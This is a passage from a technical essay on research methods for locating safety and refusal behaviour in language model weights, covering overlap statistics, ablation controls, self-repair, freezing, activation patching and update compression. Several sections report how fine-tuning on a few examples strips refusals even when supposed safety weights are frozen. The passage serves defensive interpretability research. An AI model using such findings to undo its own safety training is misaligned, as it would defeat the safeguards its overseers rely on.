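```

By the same reasoning, Wanda's value of 0.57 is consistent with a core that makes up between 57% and 93% of each region. NLSR's value of 0.01 on Mistral is consistent with a core of at most 9%, so that result is poor even at the upper limit.

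The overlap between pairs of regions helps to show which case applies. All three arrangements below have a ten-way IoU of 0.29.

| Arrangement | Core's share of each region | IoU between two regions |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight outside the core is in only one region | 80% | 0.67 for every pair |
| Nine regions are identical and the tenth differs | 45% | 1.00 among the nine, 0.29 with the tenth |
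| Each weight outside the core is missing from only one region | 31% | 0.86 for every pair |

Ten equally sized regions with a ten-way IoU of 0.29 must have an average pairwise IoU of at least about 0.5. The published numbers therefore look low partly because a weight must appear in all ten regions to count toward the overlap.

The second arrangement resembles what Li and colleagues found when they compared pairs of datasets. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, with utility neurons removed, every pair that included the original dataset had an overlap at least 0.10 lower than any other pair. When they added datasets one at a time and left the original until last, adding it lowered the IoU by 23.7%. When they reversed the order, adding the last new sample lowered the IoU by only 3.3%. The nine new samples share a source, so the experiment has two sources of data rather than ten, and the ten-way figure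 depends heavily on a single comparison between those two sources.

Research on circuits suggests that it helps to separate resampling from a change of source. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that a better search method made circuits vary less when the same data was resampled, but that different prompt templates activated distinct circuits. Disagreement between samples from one source is therefore a sign of a noisy method, while disagreement between sources could reflect something real about the model.

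Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one of five categories of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, the closer two categories were in meaning, the more their regions tended to overlap, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda results fit the idea that the model uses somewhat different weights for different harms. But five categories give only ten pairs, and the SNIP correlations on the 7B model were not statistically significant.

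Pairwise values can also obscure how many components are stable, so the most informative addition is a count of how often each component appears. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports such counts for the connections in 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small under varied settings. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30%, and only 7 in more than 80%. A similar table for safety regions would show whether a region has a stable core surrounded by components that vary, or no stable core.

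### Overlap by chance and overlap for the wrong reason

*An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists correction for chance among the properties that a stability measure should have. Two random regions that each contain a share q of the weights have an expected IoU of about

q / (2 − q).

This is 0.5% when q is 1%, and 11% when q is 20%. For ten random regions, it is practically zero. When q is 1%, the chance that a given weight is in all ten is one in 10²⁰. SNIP's 0.29 is therefore far above chance, and even NLSR's 0.01 is about 100,000 times the value for random regions. Chance matters more when regions are large. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the instability of discovered circuits, calculated from their mean pairwise Jaccard index, was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The discovered circuits were more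 stable than random ones, but by much less than a reader would infer from the 0.27 alone.

Random regions are an easy baseline to beat, though. A method that chose the largest weights in each matrix would select the same weights for every dataset and have an IoU of 1, without using any information about safety. SNIP and Wanda also favour large weights, which explains some of their stability. Wanda also favours weights whose inputs are large on almost any text. This could explain why it is more stable than SNIP, but it would not make Wanda better at finding safety.

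The drop in IoU after removing utility weights supports this concern. Removing weights at random would shrink the core and the union by the same proportion and leave the IoU unchanged. With a cutoff of 1% for both lists, SNIP's IoU on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.29 to 0.20, so at most 69% of the core survived (0.20/0.29). At least 31% of the weights that SNIP selected every time were therefore also utility weights. The same calculation on this model gives at least 46% for Wanda and at least 74% for SafeNeuron, which means that much of what these methods find consistently is not specific to safety.

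A better baseline would come from running the same method, with the same cutoff, on ten datasets for an ordinary task such as translation. If safety regions overlap with translation regions almost as much as with one another, the method is mostly finding weights that the model always uses.

### Different regions with the same function

Overlap can also understate how similar two regions are. Suppose two weights in the same row always receive the same input. Changing either one has the same effect, and a tiny difference in the data could determine which ranks higher. If one region contains only the first weight and another contains only the second, the regions have no overlap but work identically. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares stability measures that, unlike the IoU, allow for such substitutes.

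Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, showed that this happens in language models. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using input words from different frequency bands. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but the connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. Connections that appeared in the circuits for most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. The search apparently picks one of many equivalent circuits each time, so different connections don't necessarily mean different mechanisms.

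A transfer test revealed this by measuring a circuit under a different condition from the one used to find it. A safety version would find a region using requests about drugs, remove it, and test whether the model still refuses requests about cybercrime. If removing any one of several regions with little overlap breaks refusals in every category, the regions are probably interchangeable parts of one mechanism. If removing each region affects only its own category, the differences between them are real. Li and colleagues compared only the lists of components and leave the link between overlap and behaviour to future work.

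Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety neurons transfer across datasets in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They compared models before and after preference training for safety and ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations differed. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, from the safer model into the earlier one while it generated text. This recovered more than 90% of the safer model's score. The neurons came from one dataset of harmful conversations, and copying their activations also made answers safer on four other benchmarks. Repeated trials found essentially the same neurons.

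### More stable results from NeST

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against Li and colleagues' conclusion. Its method makes models safer by training only selected neurons. For each layer, it trains a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their MLP activations, then selects the neurons to which the classifier gives unusually large positive weights. Across ten models, the neurons selected before and after switching harmful datasets had an average Jaccard index of 90.2%, ranging from 83.9% to 94.9%. Changing only the random seed for training the classifier gave a lower average of 76.8%, and 63.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

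Each of these numbers compares two sets, so they are not directly comparable with a ten-way IoU. If ten regions of equal size shared a common core and did not otherwise overlap, a pairwise value of 76.8% would correspond to a ten-way IoU of 0.40, which is within SNIP's range. A pairwise value of 90.2% would correspond to 0.65, which is within Wanda's. The true ten-way values could be higher or lower, depending on how the neurons outside the core overlap. Still, the difference between the two papers' results is smaller than it appears from their headline numbers.

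The dataset comparison was also a fairly weak test, because it changed the harmful prompts but kept the same harmless ones, which provide half of the contrast that the classifier learns. If both runs also used the same seed, as seems likely from the fixed settings, the shared starting point could have made the classifiers more alike. This might explain the odd result that new data changed the selection less than a new seed did. A stricter test would change the harmful prompts, harmless prompts and seed together.

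Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the seed effect to neurons near the cutoff and to redundant neurons. This is plausible, since a small change in score can move a neuron across a sharp cutoff. One could check it by calculating the overlap at several cutoffs, or by testing whether the neurons that drop out had scores just above the cutoff. Even if every seed selected the same neurons, this would only show that the classifier consistently finds the same neurons that respond to harmful prompts. Refusals need not depend on those neurons, just as they need not depend on the attention heads that Wei and colleagues probed.

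### Shuffling the mask

A score can appear to identify individual weights without doing so, as happened with SNIP in image classification research. SNIP was designed to score the weights of an untrained network so that the lowest-scoring ones could be deleted before the rest were trained. Two groups tested it in that setting in 2020. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled which weights were kept within each layer, without changing how many were kept. The trained networks were just as accurate, and sometimes more so. SNIP's scores were useful for setting how many weights to keep in each layer, but using them to choose individual weights added nothing.

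Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) found the same in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*. They also corrupted the data used for scoring, by giving the images random labels and scrambling their pixels, and the resulting masks worked as well as those from real data. So did random masks that kept a simple, hand-designed proportion of the weights in each layer. With 90% of a VGG19 network's weights removed, accuracy on a standard image test was 93.8% with a random mask and 93.7% with SNIP's mask.

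*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) offers a partial explanation. Shuffling within layers barely changed the distribution of the surviving weights' values. For SNIP, pruning at random across the whole network changed it three to five times as much. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) attribute the failure to scores that ignore interactions between weights. Their method searches for a whole mask at once and passes the shuffling test.

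The positions of safety weights probably matter more than weight positions did in these pruning experiments, but this needs testing for each method. The pruned networks were untrained, so the weights within a layer were random draws with no particular roles, and later training could adapt to whichever ones remained. Researchers who study safety regions score a trained model and usually test it without further training. When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP later in training, shuffling began to reduce accuracy.

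One can adapt the test by removing randomly chosen weights instead of the safety region, taking as many from each matrix as the region has there. If refusals fall as much, the method has found only which matrices matter, or how many weights it takes to damage the model. Wei and colleagues' regions need this control even though they begin with an equal share of every row, because subtracting the utility weights leaves more in the matrices where safety and utility overlap least. The random weights should also match the originals in magnitude, as they did in Orgad and colleagues' control.

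A version of the corrupted-data test could also score the weights on the same requests paired with answers whose words are in random order. If removing the region this finds breaks refusals just as effectively as removing the original region, the original scores did not depend on the content of the refusals.

Chen and colleagues ran a version of the shuffling control for neurons. They copied the activations of 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer as in the safety set. This had no effect on safety, so layer proportions alone do not explain their result. But they had chosen the safety neurons because their activations differed most between the two models, so copying random neurons made a much smaller change. A closer control would scale up the change to the random neurons until its total size matched that of the change to the safety neurons.

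## Running ablations that support a causal claim

An importance score is a prediction about what would happen if someone changed part of a model. Testing it means making the change and measuring the model's behaviour. There are several ways to change a part, and the same part can look critical under one kind of change and irrelevant under another.

### Four interventions

| Intervention | Question | What a positive result leaves open |
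|---|---|---|
| Remove the part from the aligned model | Does the behaviour need it? | Whether the part is enough by itself |
| Add only that part of the update to the base model | Is it enough? | Whether the aligned model relies on it |
| Freeze the part during later training | Does protecting it protect the behaviour? | Whether freezing any other part of that size would work as well |
| Copy activations from one model into the other | Where does the difference act at run time? | Where training changed the weights |

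A causal claim about part of an update needs both a removal test and an addition test. Suppose the update splits into a part S and a remainder R. Adding only S to the base model tests whether S is sufficient, and adding only R, which gives the aligned model without S, tests whether S is necessary. The table shows invented refusal rates for three ways the two parts could work.

| How the update works | Base | Base + S | Base + R | Aligned |
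|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only S matters | 0% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Either part is enough | 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Both parts are needed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Only the first row describes a behaviour that is causally concentrated in S. The adding test alone cannot distinguish it from the second row, and the removal test alone cannot distinguish it from the third.

### Zeroing and reverting

Most safety experiments that remove weights do so by setting them to zero. This deletes both what alignment added and what pretraining had put there. For example, an output that promotes refusals might have two weights, each receiving an input of 1. If alignment leaves the first weight at 2.0 and raises the second from 0.3 to 0.8, the output rises from 2.3 to 2.8.

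| Edit to the aligned model | Output after editing the first weight | Output after editing the second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weight to zero | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Revert it to its base value | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Zeroing makes the first weight look far more important than the second, although alignment never changed it. Reverting the weights to their base values has no effect on the first and undoes exactly what alignment did through the second. Wei and colleagues got their 3% figure by zeroing weights. The base version of Llama 2 is public, so anyone could repeat the experiment by reverting the same weights instead.

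Reverting weights to their base-model values is the cleaner test of an update, but it can mislead because it combines weights that never worked together in training. For example, if training changes both the input and output weights of a linear unit from 1 to −1, their product, which determines the unit's overall effect, stays the same. Reverting only one of them would reverse the unit's effect and make a harmless change look critical. It is safer to revert whole units, such as a neuron with all its incoming and outgoing weights, and to check the result by copying the same trained units into the base model.

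### Controls

Intervening on a random part of the model gives a baseline for any of these interventions. The random part should match the tested region matrix by matrix, as in the shuffling test, and reverting it should undo a change of the same size. Matching only the number of weights can make the random edit too small. For example, if a region holds 3% of the weights but 20% of the update's energy, reverting a random 3% of the weights would undo only about 3% of the energy. That edit would be about √(0.03/0.20), or 39%, as large as the real one.

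For an adding test, the part also has to be small. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), another version of Chen and colleagues' paper on safety neurons, points out that copying the activations of enough neurons always restores the aligned behaviour, so it increases the number of neurons step by step to see how few are needed.

Removing random parts of a model often does less damage than removing the tested part, so random parts are a weak control. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter control on GPT-2. They searched 5,000 random sets of three attention heads and kept the 16 that best matched their chosen set in depth, damage to the task and how far they shifted the model's output. A safety study could likewise look for random regions whose removal lowers utility as much as removing the safety region does. If refusals fall just as far, the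 safety region is not specific to safety.

Measuring utility matters because general damage to a model also removes refusals. When Wei and colleagues deleted 10% of the weights at random, average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell below 50% and the model became noticeably less safe. By contrast, general damage doesn't fully explain the loss of safety from harmless fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also trained their models to answer science questions and recall news articles, then fine-tuned them on the same 100 ordinary examples that broke their safety. Both abilities declined much less than safety did.

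Broken output can bias a safety measure in either direction. A list of refusal phrases counts gibberish as a successful attack, whereas a classifier that looks for harmful content will probably count it as safe. It is better to report the shares of coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and broken text separately. Loos and Eberle (2026) report broken text separately in *KV-Cache Patching*. In one of their experiments, 17% to 41% of answers collapsed into repetition, which would otherwise have looked like a clean loss of the trained behaviour.

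### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Hydra Effect*. They disabled attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements, and later layers compensated by changing their outputs. When they disabled a middle layer, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, which is the score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities.

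Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that other components also compensate when a single attention head is removed, across several families of models and on general text. They measure this self-repair as the difference between what a head contributes to the correct word's logit and how much the logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other components have made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the logit rose after the removal.

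Self-repair happens partly because the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size before choosing a word. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division amplifies everything that is left. This amplification is especially strong when the head's output is set to zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it may account for 30% of self-repair, and they prefer to replace the head's output with one from an unrelated text. Others use the average output.

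Gong and colleagues give an example of how much a removal test can miss. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible. The logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 2.57 on average over such sentences, but removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing those as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The researchers find such backups by measuring each component's contribution before and after removing the main heads and looking for contributions that grow.

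Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They argue that the compensating components already push against the main one in the intact model, and that removing the main one just releases this opposition. They studied how models judge statements true or false, and describe each intervention by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the main component has its normal activation, at 0 it has a neutral value, and at −1 it has the activation from a matching statement of the opposite kind. Another component's contribution to the judgement is then close to a straight line:

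contribution = a + γλ

If a is 1 and γ is −1, the contribution is 0 in the intact model, 1 at the neutral dose and 2 at the opposite one. The component looks like a dormant backup that switches on, but it follows the same linear rule throughout. Gong's before-and-after comparison would also identify it as a backup, so that method can't distinguish between the two accounts. Measurements at intermediate doses can, because a switch would put a bend in the line relating contribution to dose. Ahmad and colleagues found that straight lines predicted the contributions at intermediate doses well, and 68 of the 81 components they tested had a slope clearly different from zero. They had selected these components for their visible connection to words for truth and falsity, so other kinds of self-repair may still exist.

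The dose also shows why zeroing an activation is hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The neutral value is 4, and each unit of dose is worth 2. Zero is then at λ = −2, twice as far from neutral as the value for the false statement, so zeroing the neuron sends a strong signal for "false" instead of removing its signal.

Studies of safety neurons have begun to include controls and search for backups, which are neurons that compensate when others are removed. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examines models that process images as well as text. It replaces each safety neuron's activation with its average over safe requests and compares the effect with that of doing the same to 300 control neurons, distributed across the layers in the same proportions. It then repeats the search to find backups. The equivalent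 in weight experiments would be to revert the region, look for parts whose removal now matters more, and revert those too. If removing a region leaves refusals intact and nobody has looked for backups, the region may still produce much of the refusal behavior in the intact model.

### Freezing

Self-repair happens while the model runs, without any training, whereas freezing experiments test what happens when the rest of the model can learn. The table gives the full results of Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment on Llama2-7B-chat, measured as the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on ordinary examples. The results show how much this share depends on the amount of training.

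| Share of all weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing 10% of the weights, over three times the size of the supposedly critical region, made practically no difference. Freezing two thirds of them helped considerably against fine-tuning on 10 examples, but hardly at all against fine-tuning on 100. Even the benefit at 10 examples may not come from protecting safety weights, since training only a third of a model could slow any change. Freezing an equal number of random weights would test this, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

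The experiment shows that keeping these weights intact is not enough to preserve refusals once the rest of the model has changed, but not that the original model could refuse without them. Wei and colleagues suggest that new pathways explain the loss of refusals. The frozen weights might also receive different inputs because earlier layers have changed, or later layers might respond differently to their outputs. One could distinguish these explanations by giving the frozen weights the inputs they received before fine-tuning. If refusals returned, the old mechanism would still be working and would only have lost its usual input.

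The results of similar experiments on whole layers also depend on the amount of training. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the same Llama model on 10 examples that give it a new, obedient identity raised the success rate of harmful requests to 99.8%. Freezing the bottom three layers lowered the rate to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six lowered it to 1.2%.

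*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests a stronger attack, in which the attacker knows which layers are frozen and trains the others. With 18 of 32 layers frozen, refusals fell from 92–96% to at most 1%, the same as with nothing frozen. Refusals also fell to 1% or less when the study froze the layers chosen by SPPFT, a defence that freezes a band of middle layers, and when it froze a size-matched control. A check for incoherent text removed none of the frozen models' answers, so broken output does not explain the drop in refusals. Freezing protected refusals when the amount of training was small enough, but the limit differed between models. The successful defence against 10 examples is therefore compatible with the failures against 100.

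In the same study, whether freezing appeared to work as a defence depended on the measure. Freezing reduced the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated unsafe, which on its own would suggest that it at least partly worked. But refusals stayed below their original level in every model.

A model can also refuse without the old mechanism fully recovering. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tracked a fixed set of safety-associated neurons through 600 steps of harmful fine-tuning, which suppressed many of them. A defence applied during training kept the model refusing, but not all of the suppressed neurons recovered. This is consistent with the idea that different internal states can support refusal, although the paper measured the neurons' activity, not whether the refusals depended on them.

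### Patching activations between models

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If an activation copied from "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that activation is enough to produce the difference between the two answers. To study alignment, researchers instead give the base and aligned models the same text and copy activations from one to the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of outcome measure and altered input could change which components appear important, so a location that appears important under only one setup deserves little confidence.

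Even a reliable patching result shows only where a difference acts, which can be far from the weights that cause it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured both locations in two models with published checkpoints from each training stage. Post-training had made the models worse at judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another showed that the responsible weight changes were in the early layers. Patching activations, however, showed that the difference acted from the middle layers onwards, at the words of the question that followed the text. For a different judgement, whether a negated statement is true, the responsible weights were in the middle layers. Both locations can therefore depend on the behaviour.

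In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for following instructions, such as answering only in capital letters. They copied the weights of single neurons and attention heads from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base model, and measured how much of the tuned model's internal response to the instruction this reproduced. They then did the same with activations. Weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers, while activation patching picked out attention heads in middle layers. Removing a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model achieved little. Removing the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered more. The heads probably pass on a signal that the neurons create.

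Testing every neuron this way in a 13-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of 20 days. A shortcut that multiplies each weight's change by the gradient took 28 seconds. The two methods agreed on 49% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model and 80% in a smaller one. The shortcut is useful for choosing candidate neurons, but confirming them requires the exact test.

Patching in both directions tests whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour and whether it is necessary. Loos and Eberle did this with the KV cache, which stores the results a model uses to refer back to earlier text. They used LoRA to train three models on 12 behaviours, including refusing harmless requests. The base model began to refuse when it used the trained model's cache, and the trained model mostly stopped refusing when it used the base model's. Skills such as extracting structured records generally did not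 transfer. Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the markers that separate the user's message from the answer. Models trained with full fine-tuning or higher learning rates relied less on their own cache, so the training method can affect where a behaviour appears to be located.

### Locating facts and editing them

The best-known warning against confusing these questions is *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations at a few layers, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. They then used the ROME method to rewrite each fact by editing one layer at a time.

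Editing a fact worked no better at the layers where tracing had located it than at other layers. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion held when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and some happen to do so, which allows an edit at a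 different layer to override it. They tested only short factual statements and two models, so the result may not carry over to refusals.

A successful edit does not confirm that the behaviour is located in the edited region. If changing one region makes a model refuse again, changing another might have done so too. *Weight Patching* tests weights and activations separately, and its results suggest that localisation is more useful for choosing which weights to edit when it tests the weights directly.

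### One layer in one model

Chaudhury's claim that preference alignment is localised in a middle layer relies on activation patching alone, with 80 preference pairs and a single pair of 1-billion-parameter models. Chaudhury measured how much each patch into the base model changed the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers. Patching in random noise or the base model's own activations had almost no effect, and the effect grew steadily with the strength of the patch. These controls make it unlikely that any disturbance would produce the same result.

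The details are harder to reconcile:

- The text says that the four components which reproduced the effect hold about 15% of the variance in the activations, but the accompanying table gives 0.986.
- The peak is at layer 8, while the test with four components used layer 9.
- One figure labels the tuned model as trained with DPO, and the method section says it had supervised fine-tuning.
- A regression meant to confirm the role of layer 8 gives it a coefficient of −0.18, so a larger difference between the models at that layer predicted a *smaller* gain.

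The variance figure matters most for the claim of low rank. If four components account for 98.6% of the variance, we would expect them to reproduce the effect, and the finding may be only weak evidence about alignment. Language models often have a few very large activations regardless of their training, so the same calculation on the base model's activations is needed for comparison.

The pattern of results is also puzzling. Copying the tuned model's complete last-layer state into the base model should make the base model answer almost exactly like the tuned one. Yet Chaudhury reports little effect from late layers, and little effect from copying the base model's activations into the tuned model. Both results would make sense if the two models already had similar margins on these 80 pairs. But then the large effect in the middle layers, about 160 units of log-probability, could not come from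 transferring the tuned model's preference to the base model.

The copied activations may change the margin because they contain information about the answers. Activations recorded while the tuned model read the preferred answer raised the margin, and those recorded on the rejected answer lowered it. If the preferred-answer activations were present while the base model scored both answers, they could make the preferred one more likely simply by carrying information about its words. Copying the base model's own activations on the preferred answer into its run on the rejected one would test for this. The tuned model's unpatched margin would show how large a difference there was to explain. Any claim about where alignment changed the weights would also require reverting each layer of the tuned model to its base weights in turn.

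## Why a compressible update need not be a concentrated one

Ablations directly test whether a behaviour depends on one part of a model, but researchers often run one of two easier experiments instead. In one, they train only a few parameters and find that the model still learns the behaviour. In the other, they compress a finished update and find that the model keeps the behaviour. Neither result implies that the behaviour depends on a small part of the update, although people often read both that way.

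An update can be compressible without being concentrated. Suppose one output of a model has 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and the model refuses harmful requests once that output has risen by at least 8. Ordinary training raises each weight by 0.1.

| Change to the weights | Rise in the output | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 weights rise by 0.1 | 10 | Yes |
| Any one weight rises by 10, and the rest stay fixed | 10 | Yes |
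| Any 10 of the ordinary changes, each multiplied by 10 | 10 | Yes |
| The ordinary changes, with any 20 of them reverted | 8 | Yes |

Training a single weight is enough to teach the model to refuse, and a tenth of the ordinary update reproduces the behaviour. But no particular weight is necessary, because the model still refuses after any 20 of the weight changes are removed.

### Deleting most of an update at random

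*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known compression result of this kind, DARE ("drop and rescale"), for merging fine-tuned models. DARE deletes each entry of the update with probability p and multiplies the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, it drops about 90% of the entries and makes the rest ten times as large.

In models fine-tuned to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code, dropping 90% of the update's entries usually did little harm. The 70-billion-parameter WizardMath model still performed well with 99% dropped, although the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed at that level. Without rescaling, dropping only 30% or 40% of the entries noticeably reduced performance.

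Each entry of the update contributes c = Δw × x to one output of the layer, where x is the entry's input. Let b be 1 if DARE keeps the entry and 0 if it drops it.

```
change before dropping:   h  = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ
change after dropping:    h' = (b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + bₙcₙ) / (1 − p)

mean of h'      =  h
variance of h'  =  p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)
```

The mean is right because each b averages 1 − p, which the rescaling cancels. The variance of each b is p(1 − p), and dividing by (1 − p)² leaves p/(1 − p). Yu and colleagues derived only the mean, but a correct average is little comfort when one drops the entries only once. The typical error, as a share of the intended change, is

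√(p/(1 − p)) × √(c₁² + … + cₙ²) / |c₁ + … + cₙ|.

The table applies this formula to an output with 4,096 inputs.

| How the entries contribute | Typical error, 90% dropped | Typical error, 99% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| All equally, with the same sign | 5% | 16% |
| 100 equally, with the same sign, and the rest nothing | 30% | 99% |
| One entry contributes everything | 300% | 995% |
| All equal in size, 55% positive and 45% negative | 47% | 155% |

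When one entry contributes everything, randomly dropping 90% of the update usually deletes that entry, and if the entry survives, rescaling makes it ten times too strong. Random dropping works when many entries share the effect, so its success is evidence against concentration in single entries. But contributions that partly cancel also produce a large error, as the last row shows, so failure is not evidence for concentration.

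DARE's success isn't evidence against concentration in a few directions. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of ones has rank one, but its effect is spread over all 16.8 million entries. Randomly dropping 90% of them and rescaling the rest barely changes the output for an input whose entries are all equal. The new matrix is almost certainly full rank, and its stable rank is about 10, because its squared Frobenius norm has grown tenfold while its largest singular value has barely changed. DARE's success isn't evidence against localisation in one layer either, because the effect could be spread across that layer's entries.

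### The size of what one drops

When Yu and colleagues randomly dropped 10% of WizardLM-13B's fine-tuned weights, instead of entries of its update, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 67% to 9%. They took this as confirmation that the knowledge is already in the pretrained model and that fine-tuning only unlocks it.

The variance formula suggests a simpler explanation, that the error grows with the size of the entries dropped. The factor √(p/(1 − p)) is 1/3 when 10% are dropped and 3 when 90% are. If an update is a hundredth the size of the weights, and both are multiplied by similar inputs, dropping 10% of the weights adds about eleven times as much error as dropping 90% of the update. The weights would therefore be much more sensitive to dropping than the update, even if fine-tuning had taught the model something new.

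The size of the entries also explains why DARE needs the right parent model. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from a version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with extensive further training on code. When Yu and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, the entries of the difference were often larger than 0.01, compared with less than 0.0002 for the update from Code Llama. Dropping 10% of the Llama 2 difference lowered the model's score on a programming test from 63% to zero.

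Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, proved an error bound that, for p above one half, contains the same two factors as the standard deviation above. They also used DARE to drop 95% of the update in three mathematics models with 7 billion parameters. The models had solved 55% to 66% of GSM8K problems, and their scores fell by 7 to 21 percentage points. With 99% of the update dropped, they solved none.

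With 99% of entries dropped, a smaller multiplier brought the best accuracy back to between 21% and 36%. It weakens the intended change, but also the random error. For an output with 100 equal contributions, the formula gives the smallest total error when the usual multiplier of 100 is cut to about 50. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) similarly multiplies the usual factor by a number between 0.5 and 1. It combines random dropping with storing the surviving entries in four bits. With 95% of entries dropped for 7-billion-parameter models and 97% for 13-billion-parameter models, average scores were slightly higher than before compression.

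One of those models was Llama 2 Chat, whose refusals Wei and colleagues studied. But *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* scored it on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true, so the result doesn't show whether its refusals would survive compression. Repeating the compression and measuring refusals would take little compute and would test whether Llama 2's safety update depends on a few individual entries.

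Choosing which entries to keep matters more when an update is large. Deng and colleagues tested this on MetaMath-llema-7B, whose entries had moved by 0.017 on average. The table gives GSM8K accuracy.

| Share of the update dropped | Random entries (DARE) | Smallest entries | Entries with the lowest Wanda scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 30% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
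| 50% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 54.5% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% |

Accuracy halves even when the best-scoring 40% of entries are kept, so this result does not show that a few important entries produce the behaviour. Part of the advantage of deleting the smallest entries also comes from making a smaller edit, since this changes the weights much less than deleting random entries and enlarging the rest.

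### One bit per entry

Another kind of compression keeps every entry but stores it at low precision. BitDelta stores only the sign of each entry and, for each matrix, the average size of its entries. If the entries follow a bell curve, the error in the weights is about 60% of the size of the update. Yet *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss of performance as modest. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, giving the entries random sizes with the right average worked about as well as giving every entry the average size. With four bits per entry, the compressed models did at least as well as the originals.

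This is also evidence that the update is not concentrated in single entries. If one entry in a matrix of 4,096 entries held nearly all of the update, replacing each entry's size with the average would shrink that entry to about 1/4,096 of its original size.

Robustness to this kind of error doesn't make an update robust in general. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues divided the entries of an update into two groups, multiplied one group by a factor k and rescaled the other to compensate. With k = 0.9, the model solved 76% of GSM8K problems whether they grouped the entries at random or by sign. When they grouped the entries by the sign of each entry times its gradient, so that all the changes pushed the loss in the same direction, accuracy fell to 27%.

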